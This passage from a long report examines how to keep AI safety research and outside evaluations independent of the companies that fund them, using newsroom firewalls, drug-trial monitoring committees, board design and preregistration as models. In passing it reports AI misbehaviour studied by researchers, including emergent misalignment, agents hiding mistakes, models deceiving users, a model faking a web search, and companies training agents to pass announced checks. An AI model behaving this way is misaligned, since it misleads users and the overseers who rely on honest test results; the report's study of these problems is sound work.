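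The weak point of a firewall is the publisher, who is responsible for both sides and knows that next year's income may be $2 million lower. The problem is worse at small nonprofits, where the director who asks a foundation for a grant often approves the research reports too. A group of ten people can't afford two separate staffs, but it can give its head of research the final say on findings and bar the director from editing drafts.

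Many members of the Institute for Nonprofit News, an association of American nonprofit newsrooms, use its standard policy. A newsroom that adopts it keeps a firewall between coverage decisions and all sources of revenue, gives donors no right to review or influence its articles, and names everyone who gives $5,000 or more a year. A donor may still pay for coverage of a particular subject, such as water pollution, so the firewall protects what reporters write about the subject but not the decision to cover it. Transluce goes a little further by banning money that puts a subject off limits.

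### Two tests of newsroom firewalls

Editors generally believe their firewalls work. When Nyilasy and Reid (2011) surveyed American newspaper editors, 70 to 90% reported pressure from advertisers, but the great majority said they did not give in. In 1996 Kiplinger's Personal Finance printed similar assurances from editors at several personal finance magazines, including Money, SmartMoney and Kiplinger's itself.

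Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, tested whether advertising predicted which mutual funds those three magazines and two national newspapers mentioned between 1997 and 2002. They compared each fund's mentions with what its management firm had spent on advertising in the same publication over the previous year. They controlled for what a good adviser would consider, such as past returns, fees and ratings, and for the firm's advertising elsewhere, since firms that advertise heavily might run better funds.

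| Publication | Share of advertising revenue from mutual funds | Effect of $1 million of advertising on a typical fund's chance of a favourable mention |
|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's | 28% | Rises from 0.08% to about 0.18% |
| SmartMoney | 16% | Rises from 0.2% to about 0.4% |
| Money | 15% | Rises from 0.5% to about 0.7% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | None detected |
| The New York Times | 1.1% | None detected |

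Each fund's chances of being recommended were small because the magazines had so many to choose from, but advertising had a substantial effect on their recommendations. Eight or nine of the funds on Money's annual list of 100 seemed to be there because of advertising. At the other two magazines, more than a fifth of the favourable mentions seemed to be due to advertising.

Firms choose where to advertise, so some hidden quality could have led to both the advertising and the praise. Two further results make that less likely. Firms that started advertising in Money in the six months before its list came out were more likely to appear on it than firms that did not. Advertising also predicted favourable mentions but not unfavourable ones, whereas greater reader interest should have increased both.

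The two newspapers may have had better firewalls, but they also depended less on mutual funds, which supplied less than 4% of each newspaper's advertising revenue and at least 15% of each magazine's. The Wall Street Journal column in the study also rarely recommended funds, so it had fewer chances to favour advertisers. The comparison therefore supports limits on financial dependence, such as the caps on auditors' fees, at least as strongly as it supports firewalls.

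The bias probably cost readers little. Reuter and Zitzewitz estimated that funds that made the lists because of advertising later performed about as well as the funds they displaced. Consumer Reports, which accepts no advertising, did not pick better funds. The American share funds it recommended trailed their peers by 0.13 percentage points a month, though the gap was not statistically significant after adjusting for risk.

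An earlier study by Reuter of the magazine Wine Spectator offers a closer parallel to AI testing. The magazine said it tasted wines blind, yet advertisers' wines scored slightly higher than expected from the ratings of a rival that took no advertising. Reuter linked about half of the gap to the magazine's choice of which wines to taste again. An AI evaluator that reran its tests whenever an important client's model did badly could introduce the same bias without altering any scores.

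Readers' and advertisers' interests conflict more clearly over safety recalls than over fund recommendations, because drivers want to know about faulty cars and carmakers would rather they heard less. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) found that, from 2000 to 2014, American newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The effect was especially strong for severe recalls, which do the most damage to a manufacturer's reputation. The study also found suggestive evidence that less coverage was associated with more fatal accidents.

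Competition from other newspapers for readers reduced the bias, presumably because a newspaper gains little by burying a recall that its rival will report. Competition from online platforms for advertising increased it, presumably because a newspaper that is losing advertisers has more reason to avoid offending those it has left. By the same reasoning, a firewall at an AI evaluator would be most likely to fail when money is short and nobody else can test the model.

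Neither study compared newspapers that had strict firewalls with newspapers that had none, so the bias might have been much worse without firewalls. The studies do show that an editor's sincere assurance is poor evidence that a firewall is working. They also show that outsiders can check a firewall by comparing what an organisation publishes with who pays it. An evaluator with several paying clients could allow the same check by publishing all its results and fees.

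### Data monitoring committees

In many drug trials, a data monitoring committee sees how patients on each treatment are doing while the trial is running, but the sponsor, the researchers and the patients do not. The committee usually consists of a few doctors and a statistician who take no other part in the trial. At agreed points, it recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. If 60 patients have died on the new drug and 30 on the old one, the committee can recommend stopping the trial early.

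This arrangement makes it harder for a sponsor to watch for disappointing results and close the trial before they become conclusive. But the sponsor commonly appoints and pays the committee's members, and normally decides whether to follow their advice. The committee's discussions are confidential, so the public may never learn that a sponsor rejected a recommendation.

A committee is much stronger if it can also report to someone other than the company. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee thought the company had relied on outdated figures, and told both AstraZeneca and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a government body helping to run the trial. The institute made the concern public within a day of the announcement, so the company could not keep the disagreement private.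 Two days later AstraZeneca released an updated, slightly lower figure of 76%.

A monitoring committee would suit a long study of people who use AI, such as a trial of whether a chatbot worsens depression. The company could supply the chatbot without seeing which group was doing worse. A committee would add less to an afternoon-long test of a model, because there is little time to interfere between the first result and the last.

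### JAMA's statistician rule

A drug company's own statisticians answer to the company. Medical journals can't change that, but they can refuse the company's papers. In July 2005 JAMA began to require that a statistician at an academic institution independently analyse the data from industry-sponsored trials. According to American Medical News (2010), JAMA's editor, Catherine DeAngelis, valued the rule because she could call the institution's dean if anyone doubted the analysis.

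In *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies*, Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010) counted the randomised trials in JAMA and two rival journals in the three years before the rule and the three years after. They classed a trial as industry-backed if a company provided any of the money or materials.

| Journal | Industry-backed trials before | After | Share of the journal's trials before | After |
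|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 107 | 63 | 60% | 47% |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 155 | 196 | 60% | 71% |
| The Lancet | 106 | 129 | 53% | 61% |

JAMA published 44 fewer industry-backed trials, while its other trials fell only from 71 to 70. The two rivals together published 64 more industry-backed trials. Wager and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that companies had taken their papers to journals with easier rules, which fits rumours of a boycott when the rule began. If so, the rule may have changed where companies published without making the medical literature more reliable.

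The breakdown by funding type fits that explanation less well. Trials funded wholly by industry fell only from 49 to 39. Trials funded jointly by companies and others fell from 23 to 5, and those for which companies provided only materials fell from 35 to 19, although academics usually analysed both kinds anyway. JAMA could not supply acceptance rates by type of funding, so the declines may reflect more rejections by its editors or companies avoiding the journal.

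JAMA dropped the rule in June 2013. DeAngelis's successor, Howard Bauchner, wrote that over the previous two years the extra analyses had generally not changed the results meaningfully. Policy & Medicine's *JAMA drops requirement for independent statistical analysis for industry funded trials* (2013) gives further reasons, including wider access to trial protocols and more data sharing. No other major journal had adopted the rule, according to American Medical News (2013).

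Bauchner's evidence is weaker than it seems. If companies sent their doubtful trials elsewhere, JAMA's statisticians would have seen mostly sound ones. Companies that expected an outsider to repeat their analysis also had reason to get it right the first time, much as Gujarat's auditors became more accurate when they knew someone might re-measure their readings. Wager and colleagues did not measure whether JAMA's trials became more reliable, so the rule may have worked well for JAMA's own readers. A single AI conference that required outside reanalysis of company papers would probably lose some of them too, so the requirement would have more force if the main conferences adopted it together.

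### What makes a board independent

A firewall is weakest where one executive is responsible for both the money and the research, and a board can protect it there. For example, an AI company could set up a five-member board and promise that the board, rather than management, will decide whether its safety team can publish a paper.

The value of that promise depends first on who picks the members. If the chief executive picks all five, they may feel they owe the executive their seats even if they own no shares. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen measured the share of directors at American companies who had joined after the current chief executive took over. As that share rose, boards became less likely to replace a chief executive for poor performance, and they paid the chief executive more. A count of independent directors who had arrived before the chief executive predicted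 how well a board did its job better than the usual test of independence, which is whether directors have other ties to the company. These boards oversee businesses, not research, but a publication board could easily develop the same loyalty. Universities or scientific academies could nominate some members to reduce that risk.

The power to remove board members matters as much as the power to appoint them. If a company can remove a member without giving a reason, it can get rid of a critic without mentioning the criticism. Meta can remove its Oversight Board's trustees without giving a reason at certain times. Renewable paid terms also give members a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A member who earns $200,000 a year and wants another three-year term has $600,000 at stake. A single six-year term at a fixed salary would remove that incentive.

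A board also needs its own sources of information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If a publication board sees only the papers management sends it, it cannot object when management suppresses a paper it has never heard of. Researchers should be able to send the board drafts directly, and it should have at least one staff member whom the company did not choose.

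Even a well-informed board may lack the power to act. If it can approve a paper but management can halve the team's budget afterwards, researchers will hesitate to ask for approval. If its decisions are only advice, it needs the right to publish them, or nobody outside will know when the company ignores them. The company must also not be able to change the board's powers after a dispute. In 2023, Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would eventually elect most of its directors. Anthropic explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That is a sensible precaution against a reckless trust, but it also limits how far the trust can oppose the shareholders.

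Formal power can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its clear legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The staff may have been right, since the directors never explained their decision well. But a board is unlikely to use a power if using it could destroy the organisation. Approving one embarrassing paper is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so a board with that narrower job might find it easier to act.

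### Safety research inside AI companies

A research team inside an AI company gets its budget, computing power, promotions and permission to publish from the company whose products it studies. Like an outside sponsor, the company has good reason to review papers for security risks and trade secrets before publication, but it can also use that review to remove findings that are merely embarrassing.

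In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its usual checks on research papers. Reuters reported in December of that year that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as facial analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. This was almost the reverse of a newsroom firewall, because staff responsible for the company's reputation could influence a study before it began.

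Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's team on AI ethics, left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research and that the company had accepted her resignation, while she said Google had fired her. The paper still appeared in 2021. Two of its authors worked at the University of Washington, so Google could not stop publication by controlling its own staff.

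More recent complaints concern OpenAI's economic research. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people close to the situation, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gives data on the jobs AI might replace as an example of such findings. At least two members of the economic research team had quit. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 and later joined METR. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

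OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had argued in a memo to staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as point out problems, because it was putting the technology into the world. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but a team that may raise a problem only when it also has a solution will be slow to report the hardest problems. OpenAI also has a record of publishing unflattering research. In 2023, its staff co-wrote a paper estimating that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work of about 80% of American workers. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they can't see any papers OpenAI may have held back.

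Miles Brundage, who later founded AVERI, had made a milder version of the same complaint when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He thought it reasonable for a company to put some limits on publication, but OpenAI's had become too restrictive for him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team he led, which advised on readiness for highly capable AI, and distributing its staff among other teams. Its economic researchers moved as well. Reorganisations like this show how little protection a team has when management can dissolve it, even if they are not aimed at anyone's findings.

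OpenAI has since moved further from separate reporting lines. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) describes a plan to replace the head of safety with one executive in charge of both research and safety. The change could help safety staff influence training decisions that a separate department might hear about too late. It also makes one person responsible for both producing better models and reporting what is wrong with them, a conflict of interest like that of a newspaper editor who is also in charge of selling advertisements.

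Researchers have some informal protection because companies compete fiercely to hire them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. This leverage belongs mainly to the most sought-after scientists, and a junior researcher with an awkward result has much less of it.

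In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. Researchers warned that the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* covers the company's reply. A company must be able to punish dangerous leaks. But Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Employees who disagree with a company about what counts as a leak and what counts as a warning therefore have no neutral body to ask.

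Contracts at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, barred staff from criticising the company even after they left. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that researchers petitioned against the clause because they feared it could silence warnings about AI risks. Google has recently begun removing the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The company says it does not plan to enforce the clause against people who leave. One employee replied, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

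The employee has a point, since a promise not to enforce a clause is easier to reverse than a contract. Google would lose little by removing the clause from every contract if it really has no plans to enforce it. Even then, the change would protect what people say about the company but not what they publish while working there. A researcher could criticize Google but still need its permission to publish the experiment behind the criticism.

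A stronger arrangement would combine a newsroom's separation of roles with the contract terms that protect outside researchers. The company would set the safety team's budget for three years at a time, and its head would report to the independent board. Management would get one 30-day review of each paper, as an outside sponsor would under the model clause, and the board would settle disputes over what is too confidential or dangerous to publish. Public relations staff could prepare a response to the paper but could not edit it.

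The company would also publish yearly figures on how many papers the team submitted and how many management delayed, changed or blocked, with the reason for each. Few readers would object if management blocked three of 40 papers because they contained instructions for attacks, but if it cited security to block three papers on job losses, readers would want to know what the risk was. The figures would not include papers that researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal, so the board should also survey the team anonymously.

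This arrangement would not remove every conflict of interest. Many of the researchers own shares in the company, and management could still hire people who avoid awkward questions. A company that can't block embarrassing papers might also decide to stop funding the research when the three years end. That would be a serious loss, because the company's own staff can study a model long before outsiders get access to it. But journalists and regulators would probably notice if a company closed its safety team, whereas they may never hear about a paper it shelved.

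## Preregistration and registered reports

A safety team with a secure budget and an independent board can still mislead its readers by measuring ten things and reporting only the best result. The team may hardly notice, because each choice can seem reasonable at the time. Preregistration makes such choices visible by recording the plan before anyone knows the results. With a registered report, a journal also agrees to publish the study based on its plan. Medicine and psychology have used these methods for years. AI researchers have begun to preregister tests of models, but models change so quickly that the method needs some adapting.

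### How ten measures produce a favourable result

Suppose an AI company pays for a study of whether extra training makes its coding agent more honest. The researchers test the agent with and without the training on ten measures, such as how often it admits that a test failed. In fact, the training does nothing. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each measure still has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is:

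1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The researchers can then write the paper around the measure that improved and leave out the other nine. Every number in the paper would be correct, yet a useless training method would have had a 40% chance of a favourable write-up. The 40% figure assumes that the measures are independent. Measures of honesty probably overlap, which lowers the chance, but trying several ways of scoring answers or discarding failed runs raises it.

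A reader who knows about all ten measures can correct for them by requiring each to pass a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, which brings the overall chance of a false success back to about 5%. But if the reader sees only one measure, they won't know that a correction is needed.

AI companies often hope that a study will find no harm, and they can get that result more easily if they choose which measures to report. If training made an agent less honest on all ten of a study's measures, and the study had an independent 80% chance of detecting each change, the chance that at least one measure would show no significant harm would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The company could publish only that result as reassurance.

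Researchers who worry about AI can also select their evidence, even when no company is involved. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) re-examines emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. In the original work, the model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time on a preregistered set of 48 questions and 20% of the time on questions the researchers had selected. The effect was real in both cases, but the selected questions made it look more than three times as common.

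### What each safeguard changes

To preregister the honesty study, the researchers would write down their hypothesis, the main measure, the number of test runs, the rules for discarding runs and the statistical test. They would then file this plan in a registry that dates it. If the plan's main measure is how often the model admits failed tests, but the paper leads with how often it invents results, anyone who compares the two can see that the main measure changed. The researchers can still report other measures if they label them exploratory. Public registration also reveals that the study exists, even if a sponsor uses a contractual veto to block the paper.

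Preregistration leaves the incentive to switch in place, since a journal may still prefer an exciting result. A registered report addresses this by splitting peer review into two stages. Before the researchers collect any data, reviewers assess the question and methods and can ask for a better design. If the journal is satisfied, it accepts the paper in principle. After the study, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan, and the journal publishes the paper whatever the results.

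Registered reports remove the journal's preference for successful results but not the sponsor's. An evaluator that needs permission to test a company's next model still has the same reason to please that company.

### Heart trials, psychology and antidepressants

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, while all of the later ones had.

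Twelve of the 25 later trials also showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers could have chosen the main measure after seeing the results, they could have reported success in nearly half of the trials, not far below the share before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the fall. They rule out some other explanations. For example, about the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods, so a change in the use of placebos doesn't explain the fall. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

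The dates in Kaplan and Irvin's list of trials are another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Most of those 18 probably registered after they had started, so their entries were weaker commitments than plans registered before the first patient enrolled.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports from the same period. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication and fewer false positives in registered reports could plausibly explain much of the gap.

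However, the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis. A psychologist who wants to replicate a famous finding they doubt has good reason to choose a registered report, because the journal can't reject a failed replication as uninteresting. Such studies would support their hypotheses less often under any system. Still, 96% is too high to be believable, even without this comparison. If 90% of psychologists' hypotheses were true, and every study had a 90% chance of confirming a true one, just over 81% of papers would report success.

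Antidepressant trials provide better evidence of selective reporting, because researchers can compare two accounts of the same trial. A company that wants approval for a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its later-stage trials, including those it never publishes. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner's research group, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the journal articles about them. The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those in the published literature appeared positive. Of the trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published and 11 appeared in papers that, in the group's opinion, conveyed a positive outcome. The drugs looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data.

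Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. By their count, the share of negative trials that journals reported faithfully had risen from 11% to 47%. Journals exaggerated the drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. There were still eight negative trials that journals did not report faithfully. Six were unpublished, and the other two appeared only in a joint paper, which used a different method of handling dropouts and led with a positive result.

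Between the two groups of drugs, leading journals began to require registration as a condition of publication, and then the law required it too. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part in the improvement, but they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway. In their list of trials, all 22 with a registry number were published in a journal, and the six unpublished trials have no number. This could simply reflect the trials' age, since some took place before registration was normal, but it would also fit if companies find it harder to hide a trial that outsiders know about.

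### How registered trials still mislead

Registration does little if nobody compares the paper with the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed a reporting standard that lets researchers change their outcomes (the measures of success) if they declare the change, but 58 of the trials broke that standard. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without declaring them.

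Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine rejected all 20 of its letters, and JAMA, which had once required outside statisticians to reanalyse industry trials, rejected all 11. One of the editors' objections, collected in *COMPare*, was that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Editors are right that a plan can turn out to be wrong, but Goldacre and colleagues had counted every declared change as correct. The journals were therefore defending undeclared changes.

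The project did not test whether the undeclared changes made treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which the median study found a discrepancy in a primary outcome in 31% of trials. In the studies that examined the effect of switching outcomes, it favoured significant results in half the trials. Goldacre's team needed between one and seven hours to check each trial, and an AI evaluation with hundreds of tasks could take longer.

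Checking a paper against its registered plan is pointless if the plan is vague. If the researchers in the honesty study register only that they will "measure honesty", all ten measures fit the plan. They need to name one main measure and state exactly how they will score it, or commit to reporting all ten with a correction for multiple comparisons.

The date of a plan also needs to be precise. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, describes a plan time-stamped before the paper was released as a preprint. Researchers usually release a preprint after finishing their analysis, so a time stamp from before the release does not by itself establish whether the plan came before the data.

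Some researchers register a study and never report the results. American law requires researchers to report results from many drug trials, but Turner and colleagues note that the authorities had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected. A registry at least lets outsiders count the unreported studies, which they can't do for AI evaluations that nobody registered.

The hardest failure to detect is a plan that favours the sponsor from the start. An AI company could register a test of whether its coding agent hides mistakes, choose tasks so easy that the agent rarely makes any, and then follow the plan perfectly. A plan can also include a strict statistical correction, like the one in Meta's 2020 election research, that makes harm harder to establish. Preregistration makes such a study look more rigorous than it is. The Cochrane review found that company-sponsored drug trials did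 no worse than others on standard checks of method, so even a careful reader might see nothing wrong with the plan. Reviewers of a registered report are more likely to catch the problem, because they can ask for harder tasks before the study begins.

### The PREP-Eval protocol

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-phase protocol for preregistering tests of AI systems. For the coding agent, an evaluator would first state the purpose of the test and what would make the evaluation successful. In the second phase, it would choose the tasks, decide what counts as "hiding" a mistake and specify the analysis. In the third, it would write a project plan and post everything so far in a time-stamped repository, where others could comment on it.

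The evaluator would run pilot tests and collect the full data only after that. It would analyze the data in the fifth phase. In the sixth, it would draw its conclusions and add to the registration a final report explaining every departure from the plan.

The protocol suits evaluators who have no settled procedure, and Carro and colleagues expect it to help small and medium-sized teams most. They apply it to six cases, including a search for prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements and a test of a customer service agent. As of June 2026, the paper had not appeared in a journal, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cited it as a manuscript under review.

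Its weakest point is the start of the fifth phase, when the evaluator explores the data and may adjust the analysis plan before carrying it out. An evaluator could find out which measure makes the company look best and make it the main one. The final report should disclose the change, but the medical trials show that researchers often leave such changes out. It would be safer to run the planned analysis first, publish its result and treat everything else as exploratory. Pilot tests also come after registration, so many plans will need amending once the pilots reveal faults.

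*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of whether language models leave out important medical information, shows how useful a record of departures from the plan can be. The researchers planned a structured evaluation of every response in the main run but completed it for only 245 of the 3,600. They also used pilot data, which the plan had excluded, and did not carry out a registered check of the structured scores against doctors' judgements. These departures are serious, but the paper lists them in a table beside the original plan, so readers can decide how much to discount the results.

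PREP-Eval has no equivalent of a journal's promise to publish. A registered report would provide that promise, but reviewing the plan could take months, and the company might replace the model in the meantime. Evaluators that publish their own reports could get much of the benefit by asking two or three outside experts to review a plan within two weeks, then publicly committing to release the results.

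### A preregistered trial of AI help in the laboratory

The best recent example of preregistration in AI safety is a trial of whether chatbots help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked through laboratory tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions, without guidance from staff. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests).

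Before the participants began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The registered measure showed no sign that AI helped.

The most tempting alternative to the main result was growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). Among participants who completed the study, the p-value was 0.025, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Without a registered plan, a researcher who wanted to raise the alarm could have made that the headline, but Hong and colleagues reported it as a secondary result.

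They also changed several details along the way:

| Change | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easier pass mark for moving on from the first task | Day 2 | Few participants had passed |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added to the AI group's models | 7 and 18 August | The companies had just released them |
| Virus-production threshold cut to a fifth of the original | After the trial, before unblinding | Participants had received too little DNA to reach it |
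| Different statistical test for the main measure | Before unblinding | Too few successes for the original test |

The staff who assessed samples and analysed data could not see who had used AI until after unblinding. The last two changes would be alarming if the researchers had known which group was ahead, but a blinded researcher can fix a bad threshold and still cannot steer the result. Blinding therefore strengthens preregistration considerably, and AI evaluators could copy it by hiding from scorers which model produced each answer.

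The trial also shows that preregistration can't guarantee a conclusive result. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the three tasks. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is compatible with AI making success 2.6 times as likely, or only a quarter as likely. A later analysis, which they label post hoc, pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak reassurance, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones in the trial.

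The AI industry would also welcome this result, and it helped to pay for the trial. One of the three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include the three companies whose models the participants used. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, but the forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. There is no sign that either interfered, and the paper's abstract includes the more worrying post hoc estimate. A less scrupulous board might withhold an unwelcome result, but if the trial's plan is public, outsiders can at least ask why the results never appeared.

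### OpenAI's registered forecasts

AI companies can preregister their own research too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, had the new model write the next reply and counted failures in 20 categories, such as deceiving a user. Their main hypothesis was that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Their second was that they would be more accurate than forecasts based on OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts.

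The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before, by their account, anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Afterwards they found two errors, both of which had favoured their method, and corrected them. The paper gives the results at every stage:

| Version of the forecasts | p-value, main hypothesis | p-value, second hypothesis |
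|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Amended after release | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The main hypothesis failed in all three versions. If Williams and colleagues had published only the middle row, the second hypothesis would have looked like a clear success. They warn that even the final 0.047 does not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. This is unusually candid for a company studying its own product.

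The abstract, however, reports that the method outperformed the older tests but omits that it failed to beat the simple guess, which was the primary comparison. Preregistration can't stop researchers from putting their best result first, but it lets readers see that the researchers had promised to judge the method by a different result.

Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI about the second set of forecasts, because the model had already been in use for weeks and the company held the data. The registry shows when the researchers filed their plan, but not what they had seen by then. Outsiders could check this if an outside body held the data until the company had filed its plan.

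### Adapting preregistration to AI models

Researchers can often test an AI model before they preregister a study of it, so they could try fifty prompts in an afternoon and "preregister" the one that gives the answer they want. They can't do this in a drug trial, because they register it before patients have taken the drug. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to running the study on the first suitable model released after they register, so that they can't tune their prompts to it in advance.

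Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. One asked models to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which people had almost certainly written without AI. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models and looked for those that produced a false finding. In about 73% of cases, the same set-up failed to produce it on the next model. They also preregistered a test on a model that had not yet been released, and six of seven misleading set-ups failed to produce a false finding on it.

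This works best when the model is a research tool, such as one that sorts reviews. An evaluator who has to decide whether a particular model is safe can't wait for the next one. The evaluator could still register the tests before the company finishes the model, which would prevent choosing them after seeing how the model behaves.

Models can also change or disappear during a study. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a set of experiments on groups of AI agents in 16 languages, updated one registration twice because it had to substitute models. In the virus trial, the AI group's tools improved partway through. A plan should name the exact version of each model and state what will happen if the company withdraws it.

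Searching for unknown dangers is harder to plan because the evaluator can't name a failure that nobody has imagined, but it can register how it will search. Williams and colleagues registered how they would search about 700,000 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would catch anything occurring at least ten times. A failure in 0.00286% of replies would occur about 20 times on average, with at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With up to ten such kinds of failure, the chance of missing any would be at most 5%. The audit found nothing new. The calculation is sound, but the assumption is generous. The main evidence for it is that a similar audit would have caught one earlier problem, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For a hands-on search, an evaluator could register the number of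 hours it will spend and promise to report every failure above a stated level of severity.

Publishing a plan before the test can spoil it. If an evaluator announces that it will check whether a coding agent reports failed tests, the company can train the agent to do that. To avoid this, the evaluator can register the plan privately and release it with the results. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Neither method stops an evaluator from registering several private plans and revealing only the one that fits the results. To expose this, the registry would have to publish how many plans each evaluator had registered, while keeping their contents secret.

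## Terms for outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Even if an evaluator registers a careful plan, the company can refuse to release the training records the plan depends on. In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies offered to remove that obstacle by letting outside evaluators work on their premises with access close to an employee's. These embedded evaluators can learn far more than someone who tests a finished model over the internet. But they depend on the company for workspace and data, and often need its permission to publish their findings.

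### The September 2026 pledges

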